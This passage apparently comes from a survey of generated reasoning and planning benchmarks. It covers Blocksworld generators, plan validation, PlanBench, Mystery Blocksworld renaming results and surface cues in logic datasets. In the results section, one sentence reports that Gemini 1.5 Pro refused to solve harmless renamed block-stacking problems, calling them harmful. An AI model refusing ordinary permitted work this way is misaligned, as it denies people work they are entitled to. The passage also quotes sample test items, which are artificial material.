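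A generator can also start from the plan, much as FLD starts from the proof. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, took two to five random legal actions and made the resulting state the goal. The plan is valid by construction, but it may include unnecessary actions. In a trial with walks of up to 11 steps, the number of different states in a typical walk was 80% of the number of actions, because many actions undid the previous one. Emami and colleagues also tried walks that never return to an earlier state. These walks have no loops but can still be longer than necessary, so their length has the same weakness as planted depth.

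### Problems to exclude

Random sampling can produce problems that are unsuitable for a test. An initial state might put a block in two places at once. A goal might already be true, or be impossible, such as A on B and B on A. The generator might also produce the same problem twice. PDDL can't prevent any of this, because a domain file defines facts and actions but doesn't state which initial states and goals are legal. As Müller, Rudolph and colleagues (2026) note in *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning*, researchers have usually written a separate generator by hand for each domain, leaving the restrictions implicit in its code.

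Müller and colleagues had a language model write the generators instead. The user supplies the PDDL domain, a Python test of which problems are legal, and any further restrictions in first-order logic. One restriction might be that all blocks start on the table and end in a single tower. The model writes a Python program, and a fixed series of checks then runs on the problems it generates:

- The program finishes in time and produces a readable file with the requested number of objects.
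- The initial state does not already satisfy the goal.
- A standard estimate of the distance to the goal is finite.
- The problem passes the user's legality test, and the solver Z3 confirms the further restrictions.

The model receives a report of the failures and revises its program. In the final version, the same checks run on every new problem, so a mistake in the model's code leads to a rejected problem rather than a faulty test question.

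The distance estimate can miss unsolvable problems, as Müller and colleagues acknowledge. It ignores deletions, so once a fact becomes true, it stays true. For example, if A and B are both on the table, the impossible goal of A on B and B on A looks reachable because B still counts as clear after A is placed on it. The user's legality test has to exclude such goals. Running a planner is slower, but if it finds a plan, that proves the problem is solvable.

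A generator could pass all these checks by returning the same problem every time. To prevent this, Müller and colleagues also score diversity, mainly by comparing how many facts of each kind the problems contain. Their Blocksworld generator scored zero under the single-tower restriction. The score is fair because, when every block starts on the table, all single-tower goals of a given size are the same problem with the blocks renamed. A text comparison would count them as different.

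The method produced generators for ten domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, each within ten minutes. In 200 attempts per domain, every problem passed the checks. On Blocksworld without the restriction, the new generator's problems varied widely in their number of towers. The competition's handwritten generator tended to produce problems with few towers, so a model's average score on that set would mostly reflect how it handles such problems. The new generators recreated the competition's medium-sized problems, which average 236 objects, in two minutes. An earlier method based on a logic solver took 43 hours to produce fewer than half of them.

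### Running a plan through a validator

A plan validator would reject the following plan for the three-block problem:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up A.
4. Stack A on B.
5. Pick up B.

The first four actions are allowed. They lead to a state with A on B, B and C on the table, A and C clear, and the arm empty. The fifth action, picking up B, requires B to be on the table, the arm to be empty and B to be clear. B is on the table and the arm is empty, but B is no longer clear because A is on it, so the validator rejects the action.

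PlanBench uses a validator called VAL. Howey, Long and Fox built it for an earlier planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans (*Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations*, 2005). By default, VAL reports only that a plan has failed. With more detailed output, it identifies the failed action and the facts to change, in this case that B should be clear. It doesn't show how to make B clear, for example by taking A off B.

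The plan went wrong before the rejected action, when the solver picked up A at action 3. That move was legal but put A in place too early. A validator finds the first impossible action, so an auditor looking for the solver's mistake has to check the actions before it.

If the plan had stopped after action 4, every action would have been allowed, but B would not be on C. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) distinguishes VAL messages about an unmet goal, like this one, from those about unmet preconditions or invalid action parameters. There is normally no good reason to continue checking after an unmet precondition, because the domain doesn't define the effects of a forbidden action. King's College London's *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'* lists an option to continue anyway, but the plan still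 fails.

A validator is useful only if people can trust it more than the programs it checks. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) argues that VAL does not meet this standard because its C++ code for plans with timed actions is too complicated to inspect for bugs. It proposes a validator with a mathematical proof of correctness. This problem is less serious for Blocksworld, which has no timed actions. A programmer could write a second validator from the table of four actions in an afternoon and compare the results.

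A validator has to accept plans that differ from the stored one, because a solvable Blocksworld problem has infinitely many valid plans. A solver can always pick up a block and put it down again before continuing. Even the shortest plan may not be unique. If four blocks are on the table and the goal is A on B and C on D, either pair can be stacked first. *ProtoReasoning* (2025) therefore accepts any plan that passes VAL, and uses a planner's solution only when the task asks for the lowest or highest cost. The stored plan still shows that the problem is solvable and can serve as a worked example in a prompt.

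### Actions, states and search records

The known path to a solution can mean the actions in the plan, the states the plan passes through, or the record of the planner's search. For the three-block problem, the actions are the six entries in the left column of the earlier table, and the states are the seven entries in the right column. A program can compute the states from the initial state and the actions. In Blocksworld, it can also work out each action by comparing the states before and after it.

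The search record includes the possibilities the planner tried and abandoned. In the three-block problem, it might show the arm stacking A on B, followed by a return to the state with all three blocks on the table. The first four actions of the faulty plan could therefore appear in a valid search record. Nobody can reconstruct this record from the finished plan, because two planners can reach the same six actions through different searches.

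Language models can learn from any of these. Emami and colleagues trained some models on actions alone and others on actions with the full state written after each one. Beresnev and colleagues observe that worked solutions in training data usually leave out failed attempts. They added failed attempts to their own training data, along with an explicit instruction to go back to an earlier point.

How to check a model's chain of thought depends on whether it contains a list of actions, descriptions of the states, or a search. A validator such as VAL can check a list of actions. If the model also describes the states, another program has to compare its descriptions with the true states, because VAL reads only the actions and would pass a correct plan even if the descriptions were false. Such a check needs the preconditions and resulting state of each action, which *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025)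 gives in its explanation of a Blocksworld plan. If the model writes out a search, a program can check that each move was legal, but a difference from the planner's record is not an error. Comparing the search with a record makes more sense for models trained on the records of one particular search algorithm, such as A*.

### PlanBench's tasks

PlanBench has eight kinds of task. Each prompt begins with the rules of the domain and one or more solved examples.

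| Task | What the model receives | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | a new problem | any valid plan |
| Cost-optimal planning | a new problem, with a cost for each action | a valid plan with the lowest possible cost |
| Plan verification | a problem and a proposed plan | the right verdict and, for a bad plan, a reason |
| Plan execution | a state and a list of legal actions | the exact state that results |
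| Goal reformulation | the example problem again, with the goal facts reordered, added to or cut | any valid plan |
| Plan reuse | a problem that the first part of an earlier plan solves | any valid plan |
| Replanning | a plan interrupted by an unexpected change | any valid plan from the changed state |
| Plan generalization | a plan written by a fixed program with loops, and a larger problem of the same type | any valid plan |

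Plan verification and plan execution come closest to testing single steps. In verification, a model that rejects a plan has to name the first impossible action and at least one of its unmet preconditions. If all the actions are possible, it has to name an unmet goal fact instead. In one solved example, the plan has the arm lift a yellow block off a red one and then "pick up" the yellow block. All three preconditions of the second action fail because the arm is already holding the block.

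Plan execution is stricter, since every fact has to be right. In one problem, a red block is on a blue one, a yellow block is on an orange one, and the arm lifts the yellow block. GPT-4 gave all six facts of the resulting state correctly, but it failed because it also wrote that the blue block was clear, although the red block was still on it. This task tests whether a model can predict an action's effects, separately from whether it can choose a useful action.

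The other six tasks grade each plan only as right or wrong, so a plan that fails at its second action gets the same score as one that fails at its last, even though the validator can tell them apart. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest adding partial credit in future. They also examined GPT-4's failures by rerunning its plans under looser rules, in which actions needed no preconditions or deleted no facts. If a failed plan reaches the goal when preconditions are ignored, the model chose actions with suitable effects but attempted at least one whose preconditions weren't met.

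PlanBench also covers Logistics, a domain in which trucks and airplanes deliver packages. It includes versions of Blocksworld and Logistics with disguised vocabulary, such as Mystery Blocksworld.

### Adding constraints to existing problems

Blocksworld problems are now familiar, and one way to make new ones is to restrict how a solver may reach the goal. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) starts with an ordinary problem and its shortest plan, then uses the states along that plan to add a constraint that the plan violates. A constraint might require a fact to hold at every moment, at some moment, or before or after another fact. In one problem, set in a grid of rooms, the shortest plan took four actions and went through a green door. When the generator required that door to stay locked and added two other constraints, the shortest plan took 14 actions.

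In the three-block problem, for example, a constraint could require A to be on C at some point. The six-action plan never puts A on C, so the shortest plan now takes ten actions, because A has to go onto C, back to the table and then onto B.

A badly chosen constraint can make the problem unsolvable. Suppose the three blocks may never all be on the table at once. This rules out the second action of the stored plan, and no other plan works either, because C can then only move back and forth between A and B. LexiCon's generator therefore has to solve each problem again. It converts the constraints into ordinary preconditions and effects, then runs SymK, a planner that finds shortest plans. If SymK finds a plan, the constrained problem is solvable, and the program compares the length of a model's plan with the length of SymK's.

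Before validating a model's plan, a program has to convert it to PDDL. PlanBench marks an answer wrong if its program can't extract a plan, which penalizes unusual formatting. Mantenoglou and colleagues instead replace an action that doesn't match the required format with the legal action whose spelling is closest. This could also correct a real mistake, such as a reference to a block that doesn't exist.

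## Turning formulas into sentences, and what artificial text costs

The renderer's plain, repetitive English makes it easier for the scorer to turn sentences back into formulas. But it also makes the problems unlike anything people normally write, and word choice alone can greatly change a model's score.

### Templates and grammars

The simplest renderer uses templates, which are sentences with gaps. For the rule ∀x (kind(x) → young(x)), the template "If someone is … then they are …" gives "If someone is kind then they are young." A grammar builds sentences from smaller parts, so it can express the same formula in several ways. The small grammar that Saparov and He wrote for PrOntoQA can render ∀x (cat(x) → carnivore(x)) as "All cats are carnivores", "Every cat is a carnivore" or "Cats are carnivores".

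One formula can have several wordings, but if one sentence can stand for two formulas, a program can't determine which formula was meant. Saparov and He kept their grammar small enough to rule out this ambiguity. Given "Every cat is a carnivore", their parser finds a word for "all", a concept, the words "is a" and another concept. Only one pattern in the grammar fits that sequence, so the parser returns ∀x (cat(x) → carnivore(x)).

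In ordinary English, one sentence can correspond to more than one formula. PrOntoQA's generator uses "All mammals are not cold-blooded" to mean that no mammal is cold-blooded, or ∀x (mammal(x) → ¬cold_blooded(x)). But "all that glitters is not gold" has the same form, and it means only that some glittering things aren't gold. Read that way, the sentence about mammals becomes ¬∀x (mammal(x) → cold_blooded(x)), which allows some mammals to be cold-blooded. PrOntoQA's grammar excludes this reading, so the parser always recovers the original formula. A language model learned English from other text, so it could interpret the sentence either way.

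Rules inside other rules are even harder to put into English. Juran and colleagues use brackets to show where each part ends. One of their sentences begins "If Jonas studies law, then (if Tara does not drink tea" and closes the bracket only at the end. People don't normally write like this, but without the bracket a reader might not know how much of the sentence depends on the condition about Tara.

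### One rule in three styles

A test designer who wants more natural text can have people or a language model rewrite the template sentences. Here is the rule about kind people in three styles:

| Style | Sentence | How a program can recover the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Template | If someone is kind then they are young. | Run the template in reverse. |
| Crowdworker's paraphrase | A kind person will certainly be young. | Look up which template sentence it replaced. |
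| Language model's prose | In this village, kindness keeps people young. | Have a model translate it, then check the translation. |

The paraphrase comes from ParaRules, a dataset released with RuleTaker. The last sentence is invented to show the kind of prose a language model might write for a dataset such as ProverQA.

Crowdworkers rewrote RuleTaker's template sentences to make ParaRules, which has about 40,000 questions on 2,400 theories. In examples from Tafjord and colleagues, "Bob is cold" became "In the snow sits Bob, crying from being cold", and the three facts that Alan is round, blue and kind became "Alan, who is round and also kind, tends to be rather blue." A parser would have to ignore the snow and the crying, and treat "tends to be rather blue" as "is blue", although someone who tends to be blue may not be blue now.

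Tafjord and colleagues can still score proofs on this text because their proofs cite sentences by number. The scorer compares these numbers with those in the gold proof, without interpreting the sentences. This method loses some detail, since a step that cites the sentence about Alan could be using any of three facts. It also doesn't help with a chain of thought that a model writes in its own words.

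Prose from a language model is easy to produce and varied, but it can depart from the formula in ways nobody has listed. The sentence in the table, for example, limits the rule to one village. Recovering a formula from such text requires another language model, which also makes mistakes. At the error rate in Ansari and Liza's sample, about 8%, a chain of ten sentences would contain at least one mistranslation more than half the time if the errors were independent. Chen and colleagues avoided this step by having their model write its conclusions in formal notation, but such a test also measures how well the model handles the notation.

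### Invented words and familiar facts

Experimenters can vary the choice of words as they would any other setting. Saparov and He call PrOntoQA's questions "fictional" if the concepts are invented, "true" if the concepts are real and correctly related, and "false" if the concepts are real but their relations are scrambled. A false question can have premises such as "All mammals are cats."

In September 2022, InstructGPT did well on fictional questions with one or three hops. With five hops and the premises in top-down order, its proof accuracy fell to chance. Its scores on false questions were similar or slightly lower. On true questions they were much higher and did not drop between three hops and five. Saparov and He attribute this to background knowledge, since a model that has already learned what cats are can skip some steps.

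The false questions use words just as familiar as those in the true questions, yet InstructGPT did no better on them than on questions about wumpuses. The true questions were therefore probably easier because their premises agreed with what the model had already learned. The comparison isn't perfect, because Saparov and He wrote the three ontologies behind the true questions by hand, while a program generated the others at random. The true questions may have been easier for reasons unrelated to their vocabulary.

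Invented words remove the help a model gets from background knowledge, but using that knowledge is a large part of how people reason, and the test then leaves it out.

### Mystery Blocksworld

Mystery Blocksworld is the version of Blocksworld in PlanBench that changes only the words. "Pick up" becomes "attack", and a block that sits on another block "craves" it. Every plan for the original problem is still a plan after the renaming. Juran and colleagues confirmed that the two versions match in plan length, number of plans and the actions that every plan must include.

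Renaming makes no difference to a conventional planner. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, report that Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in both versions, taking about a quarter of a second for each. Language models were a different matter. These are the results for prompts without a solved example:

| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
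| Claude 3 Opus | 59.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |

OpenAI's two o1 models, released in September 2024, were among the first models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. None of the ten earlier models in the study reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld, even when given a solved example. GPT-4 scored highest, at 4.3%. Gemini 1.5 Pro has no score because it refused to answer, on the grounds that answering would be harmful.

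Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether the earlier models did poorly because they couldn't work out which new word stood for which old one. When the prompt included the translation, GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems, compared with about 35% in the original wording, so knowing what the words meant was not enough to bring it up to the original score.

O1-mini did slightly worse than Llama on ordinary Blocksworld but far better on the renamed version. Two models with similar scores on familiar wording can therefore differ greatly in how much they depend on that wording. O1-preview took an average of 83 seconds on the renamed problems, compared with 40 on the ordinary ones.

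In another version, Valmeekam and colleagues replaced the names with random strings, in case the words of Mystery Blocksworld had appeared in o1's training data. O1-preview solved 37.3% of these problems, down from 52.8%. But the prompts were also in PDDL instead of English, so the random strings may not account for the whole drop.

Newer models depend much less on familiar names. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new PDDL problems in eight domains and made a second version of each with random strings for names. They checked every plan with VAL.

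| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |

The best conventional planner solved 234 problems in each version. These problems are much harder than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks instead of five, so the scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Still, models that solved more problems with ordinary names lost a smaller share of those successes when the names were changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer chains of thought for the random strings, so unfamiliar names now lengthen its reasoning more than they increase its errors.

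Renaming doesn't always hide where a problem comes from. Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognized four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone. If it had relied on remembered solutions, renaming should have caused a larger drop in the four domains it never recognized. Instead, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the recognized domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that recognition may have helped but can't explain most of its success.

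### Choosing the replacement words

A score on renamed problems also depends on the new names. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, gave the reasoning model QwQ-32B 300 four-block problems under 15 renamings. It solved 96% of the problems in their original wording, but between 5% and 47% after renaming. It did better when the new words were unrelated to each other, and worst when they had a coherent meaning of their own, such as "open" and "close", "plant" and "harvest", or the stages of a court case.

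*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) reports a similar result on a different task, in which models had to work out the state of a game after several moves. Renaming reduced performance only slightly overall, but real dictionary words reduced it more than other replacements did. Both results suggest that words with misleading meanings hurt models more than words with no meaning. A single figure for "accuracy after renaming" is therefore hard to interpret, because another set of words could have produced a very different one.

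Random strings have no misleading meanings, but they can still affect how a model reasons. When Kharlapenko and colleagues used them, QwQ-32B recognized Blocksworld and translated the strings back into the usual actions. Its reasoning chains were about 2,000 tokens (the word fragments models read and write), compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for other renamings. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that a similar version was in the model's training data.

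They also found that over roughly the first 7,000 tokens, the model's internal representation of a word such as "attack" became more like its representations of the same action under other names. Inserting these later representations near the start of new attempts raised accuracy from 33% to as much as 43%. A long chain of thought therefore seems to help partly by giving the model time to learn what the new words mean.

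### Renaming the same problems step by step

To measure the effect of wording, an experimenter has to rename the same problems, because two random sets may differ in difficulty. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, took 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced a growing share of the predicate and action names with meaningless ones. The shortest plan for each problem kept the same length throughout. These are the scores for Qwen 2.5-72B:

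| Names replaced | Valid plans | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% | 52.0–79.9% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 47.0–75.8% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 32.9–62.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 24.2–53.0% |
| 100% | 40.0% | 26.3–55.4% |

The model solved 16 problems with every name replaced, down from 27. The sample is too small to say much about the steps in between, and the intervals for the two ends overlap slightly. Because both rows use the same problems, counting how many changed from solved to unsolved would be a more sensitive test than comparing the intervals.

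Debnath and colleagues attribute the drop entirely to how well the model could interpret the words. The model never declined to answer, and its failures were malformed or impossible actions. The words caused the drop, but some of these failures could be copying errors rather than misunderstandings, since a misspelled name counts as a failure and meaningless names are easy to misspell.

The same study also tested Qwen 2.5-72B without this control, on separately generated sets of 40 problems. The model scored 30% on Blocksworld and 35% on Mystery Blocksworld. Someone who saw only these figures might conclude that renaming does no harm.

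### "Something" and "everything"

Template English can also mislead a model by accident. Juran and colleagues gave two models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 763 problems from FLD×2 in which the premises either prove or refute a statement. Almost every error was a "neutral" answer, meaning the model found no proof either way. Among problems of the same stated length, gpt-oss-120b was 20 to 40 percentage points less accurate when the proof used a general rule.

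The wording of these rules may have been a cause. FLD×2 expresses most of them with "some", "somebody" or "something", as in "Some man is unplanned if the one is a kind of a shadowed." The intended meaning is that everything shadowed is unplanned. The models interpreted such sentences as being about one particular thing, as many human readers would. One reply read, "It does not state that every shadowed thing is unplanned."

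Juran and colleagues then reworded the 161 problems whose gold proofs used a rule of this kind. They changed only the quantifier, from "Something that" to "Everything that", and asked each model about each version three times.

| Model | Original wording | Reworded | Gain, with interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 59% | 66% | 7 points (0 to 13) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58% | 63% | 5 points (−1 to 11) |

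Both effects are borderline, since one interval starts at zero and the other includes it. The models' replies also varied from day to day. Their replies to the unchanged problems differed from those in an earlier run by as much as the effect of rewording, so Juran and colleagues compared only replies from the same day. Even if the gains are real, the models still got about a third of the reworded problems wrong, so the misleading word is at most part of the reason these problems are hard.

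### Whether the results apply to ordinary reasoning

People reason in varied language about things they know, so a critic could say that tests about wumpuses and craving blocks show little about how a model reasons in normal use. The renaming experiments partly support this objection. Changing the names can lower QwQ-32B's score from 96% to 5%, so a low score on artificial text may reflect trouble with the words more than trouble with the logic.

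Some evidence suggests that skill with template text carries over to other text. Tafjord and colleagues' model wrote correct proofs for 98.5% of ParaRules questions. But it had trained on other ParaRules examples, so this shows that a model can learn to handle paraphrase, not that practice on templates alone is enough. It did worse on the longest proofs, getting 83.1% right on the 142 questions that needed four successive inferences.

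A better test used human-written rules about birds and electrical circuits. Tafjord and colleagues tried two versions of their model, both trained only on template English. One wrote the whole proof at once and got 84.5% of the proofs right, compared with about 97% on template questions. The other derived one conclusion at a time and added each to the premises. It scored 97.0%, slightly better than on templates. Unfamiliar wording was not an obstacle in itself, but the test covers a narrow range of language, since about 80% of its 5,270 questions use the same twelve circuit rules.

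Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026), in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, tested models on ontologies that people actually use, including the medical terminology Snomed CT. OWL is a standard language for writing ontologies. A model received a conclusion and a mixture of relevant and irrelevant premises, and had to pick out the relevant ones and write a proof. When the premises were in formal notation, a program could check each step, so the step-by-step method also works outside invented worlds. When the prompt included the inference rules, OpenAI's o4-mini put 83% of its Snomed CT answers in the required format, and 93% of those contained a completely valid proof.

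Yang and colleagues then gave o4-mini the premises as English sentences. The overlap between the premises it chose and the correct ones fell only from 99.5% to 96.0%, and the share of correctly formatted answers from 92% to 84%. Irrelevant premises reduced the overlap much more, to 79% when there were twenty for every relevant one. Yang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies mainly in the logic, not in how it is expressed.

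That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. The English sentences followed the formulas closely, as in "Teacher is equivalent to a person who teaches some courses", so they were far from ordinary prose. The program also could no longer check the proofs once the premises were in English, so the experiment measured how well o4-mini selected premises but not how well it reasoned from them.

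Training on artificial text can also cause systematic errors on human-written text. Juran and colleagues trained small models partly on problems that listed every fact about a miniature world, so anything not listed was false. The models then began to treat some undecided statements as false on FOLIO, a collection of logic problems written by people. Hiding some of the facts in the training problems, so that some answers became "neutral", corrected this.

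The other reply to the objection is that artificial text makes the effect of wording measurable. Two ordinary questions usually differ in both language and logic, so nobody can tell which one made a model fail. Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld have identical logic, so any reliable difference in a model's performance must come from the words. An auditor can investigate a failure by putting the same formulas into other words and testing again, though this doesn't predict how the model will do on a contract or a medical record. A success on invented vocabulary needs less follow-up, provided that nothing in the text gives the answer away, because the model could not have known the facts beforehand.

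## Surface cues, distractors and matched pairs of questions

A surface cue is a feature of a question's wording that lets a model predict the answer without reasoning. Even questions about invented creatures such as wumpuses can contain one. In generated problems, most surface cues come from the way the program assembles its true and false questions, so a single cue can affect the whole test.

### The opposite property in PrOntoQA

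InstructGPT could guess PrOntoQA's labels almost perfectly by matching words, so Saparov and He had the generator add a rule that gives an unrelated concept the opposite property. For example, if the question is whether Sally, a cat, is a vertebrate, and the context includes the rule "Every mammal is a vertebrate," the generator might add "Every insect is not a vertebrate" at a random place. The model then has to work out whether Sally is a mammal or an insect.

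The five-hop question about Alex the zumpus has this safeguard. It asks whether Alex is hot, and the context contains both "Every dumpus is not hot" and "Every yumpus is hot." Nothing in the context implies that Alex is a yumpus, but the rules lead from zumpus through tumpus, wumpus and impus to dumpus, so the answer is "False".

The repair leaves a weaker cue. Dumpuses appear in three sentences of Alex's context, but yumpuses appear in only one, because the generator never connects the added concept to anything. A model could therefore pick the sentence whose subject also occurs elsewhere. InstructGPT evidently made little use of this cue, since its accuracy on five-hop questions in top-down order fell to chance. A designer could remove the cue by giving the added concept some rules of its own, such as "Every grimpus is a yumpus."

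### Negation in ProofWriter

In the ProofWriter test that Juran and colleagues used, 96% of the false statements contain a negation, compared with 7% of the true ones. A rule that ignores the premises and answers "False" whenever the statement contains a negation, and "True" otherwise, scores 94.5%, averaged over the two labels. The same rule scores 86.4% on English versions of problems from TPTP, a library for testing theorem provers, and 77.3% on those from QMLTP, a similar library. On their other tests, it scores between 50% and 60%.

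The cue probably comes from the practice of making false statements by negating proved ones, which ProofWriter inherited from RuleTaker. Clark and colleagues offset this with statements that the theory does not prove, using equal numbers of positive ones like "Charlie is cold" (false under the closed-world assumption) and negated ones like "Charlie is not cold" (true). Under the open-world assumption, both become "Unknown". Only questions about proved facts are still labeled "True" or "False", and most of those facts are positive. An auditor who kept only the closed-world questions with a stored proof, so that the steps could be checked, would reintroduce the cue.

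### Last mentions in Boxes

Problems about changing states also contain surface cues. Kim and Schuster's Boxes dataset (2023) describes the contents of seven boxes, then a series of operations that put objects in, take them out or move them. The model has to state what each box contains at the end. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) separates out the boxes that no operation touched, since a model can copy their contents from the initial description.

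Juran and colleagues found that the other questions in the basic version do not require tracking either. The last sentence that names an object always gives its final location, however long the story is. If a story ends with "Move the apple from Box 1 to Box 3" and "Put the key into Box 3", a model can locate both objects without following earlier events.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) cites evidence from Boxes that training on code improves tracking. But *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* used the basic version of Boxes, so the models trained on code may only have been better at finding the last mention.

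In a harder version of the data, some operations move the contents of a box without naming them. If the key is in Box 3 and the story says "Move the contents of Box 3 to Box 2", the last sentence that names the key gives the wrong box. The last-mention rule is right 82% of the time on stories with one operation and 54% of the time on stories with five or more.

### Cues that come from the logic

Some cues would appear in problems from almost any generator. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, studied problems with simple facts and rules, such as "If smart and cautious, sad", under the closed-world assumption. They sampled the problems with two programs. One drew the facts and rules at random and then worked out the answers. The other assigned the answers first and then drew facts and rules that agreed with them. Both could produce every problem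 in the set, but with different frequencies.

Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, a much smaller model than those in use today, on each kind of data. These are its accuracies by the number of successive inferences a question needs:

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
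| Answers first | Answers first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

BERT was large enough for the task. Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand so that it applied the rules one layer at a time, and this version solved every problem with up to ten inferences. Training instead produced a solution that depended on the sampler's statistics. When they trained BERT on both kinds of data, it did well on both, but its accuracy on six-inference problems fell to 55.2% when a slightly altered sampler generated problems with more alternative proofs.

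BERT used the number of rules as one of its statistical cues. In this logic, adding a rule can make a statement provable but never makes a provable statement unprovable, so statements in problems with more rules are more likely to be provable. When the rules were generated first, about half of the questions with 38 rules were true, compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules.

Zhang and colleagues removed this cue by discarding questions until, for each number of rules up to 80, half the questions were true. They had to generate ten times as many questions to do this, even though they left those with more than 80 rules unbalanced. On the balanced questions, the original model's accuracy at six inferences fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. A model trained on balanced data scored 68.1% on the answers-first questions, up from 57.3%.

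Removing several cues at once quickly becomes impractical. Among questions with 15 facts, 90.8% were true. Among those that also had 58 rules and a particular average rule length, 99.1% were true, so balancing true and false answers would take at least 56 times as many questions. A designer can balance the cues that seem most likely to matter, but not every combination of them.

These results matter most for models trained on many problems from one generator. A model that sees only eight solved examples in its prompt has little chance to learn how the number of rules relates to the answer, though it can still match words, as InstructGPT did. Testing a trained model on problems from a second sampler for the same logic is an easy check, because the rules of inference are the same and only the statistics differ.

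### Checks for cues

The usual check is to train a simple classifier on the questions without their premises. It can't reason about premises it hasn't seen, so any score above chance reveals a cue. For *JustLogic* (2025), a benchmark with the answers "True", "False" and "Uncertain", a classifier based on word frequencies reached 63.2%. The benchmark's generator put almost all true and false statements into stock phrasing but left most uncertain ones unchanged. The phrasing alone separated "Uncertain" from the other two answers with 84.6% accuracy.

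A rule based on word overlap did even better on the same benchmark, at 71.8%. *JustLogic* therefore gives each model two additional scores, one on the true and false questions only and one on the questions that the overlap rule gets wrong.

Juran and colleagues' question-only classifier scored 48% on their own problems, where chance was 33%. Their inference rules could not refute a general statement such as "every A is B", so a question of this form could be provable or undecided but never false. Adding two rules for refuting such statements reduced the score on newly generated problems to 39%, which was still above chance, so some of the cue evidently remained.

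Balancing negation means that statements with each label contain a "not" equally often. An imbalance misled Juran and colleagues when they compared two sets of training problems with the same planted depths, one in which almost every step was unavoidable and one in which most steps could be bypassed. Training on the set with unavoidable steps appeared to raise accuracy on QMLTP by 11 points, but that set also had a stronger link between negation and the "contradiction" label. When they rebuilt both sets with half of the statements under each label negated, the gain shrank to 5 points, with an interval that included zero.

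They also matched the sets for length and number of premises, and built the undecided problems the same way as the others. In an earlier comparison, the provable and refutable problems came from one generator and the undecided ones from another. The model learned to tell the two styles apart and scored 0.32 on FLD×2. When the undecided problems had the same style as the others, it scored 0.60.

If a published test already contains a cue, an auditor can separately score the questions where the cue gives the wrong answer. ProofWriter has few such questions. The negation cue gives the wrong answer on only 22 of the 400 true-or-false problems in Juran and colleagues' test, so a few answers can change the score on those 22 considerably.

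### Distractors that lack one premise

PrOntoQA's added sentence blocks a shortcut but doesn't give the solver a plausible wrong path to follow. A near miss does, because it is a proof of the statement in question with one premise missing. Suppose the question is whether Bob is green, and the real proof is that he is big, big people are rough, and rough people are green. A near miss might add that Bob is round and that anyone round and kind is green, with nothing to show that Bob is kind. A solver working backwards from "green" then finds two rules and has to work out that only one of them can complete the proof.

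Near misses also make unprovable statements harder to recognize. If the generator asked only about unrelated properties, a model could answer "Unknown" whenever the words in the question had little to do with the premises. Breaking one premise of a complete proof leaves most of the wording unchanged.

ScaleLogic breaks the proof of each wrong option at a random point. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* explains that this keeps the position of the break from revealing the answer. If the program always deleted the last rule, for example, a model could eliminate every option that didn't appear as the conclusion of a rule. The program also randomizes which statements it reverses, so counting negations doesn't help.

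### Pairs that differ in one premise

A designer can also put the complete proof and the broken one into two otherwise identical questions. The stored proof lists the premises that support the answer, so a program can edit one of them and recompute the label and the proof. Suppose the premises are that Bob is big, Bob is round, big people are rough, and rough people are green, and the question is whether Bob is green, under the open-world assumption.

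| Edit | Answer | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | True | big, so rough, so green |
| Delete "Big people are rough" | Unknown | none |
| Delete "Bob is round" | True | unchanged |
| Change "Bob is big" to "Bob is not big" | Unknown | none |
| Change the last rule to "Rough people are not green" | False | big, so rough, so not green |
| Replace "Big people are rough" with "Bob is rough" | True | rough, so green |

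Negating a premise doesn't necessarily negate the conclusion. If Bob is not big, he may still be green, so a program that reversed the answer every time it reversed a premise would store some wrong labels.

A correct answer to the original question is weak evidence of reasoning, because the model may have only matched words. Suppose the model then answers "Unknown" when "Big people are rough" is removed from the context. The question and nearly all of the context are the same, so a cue that both versions share can't explain both answers, and the model's answer must depend on something that changed.

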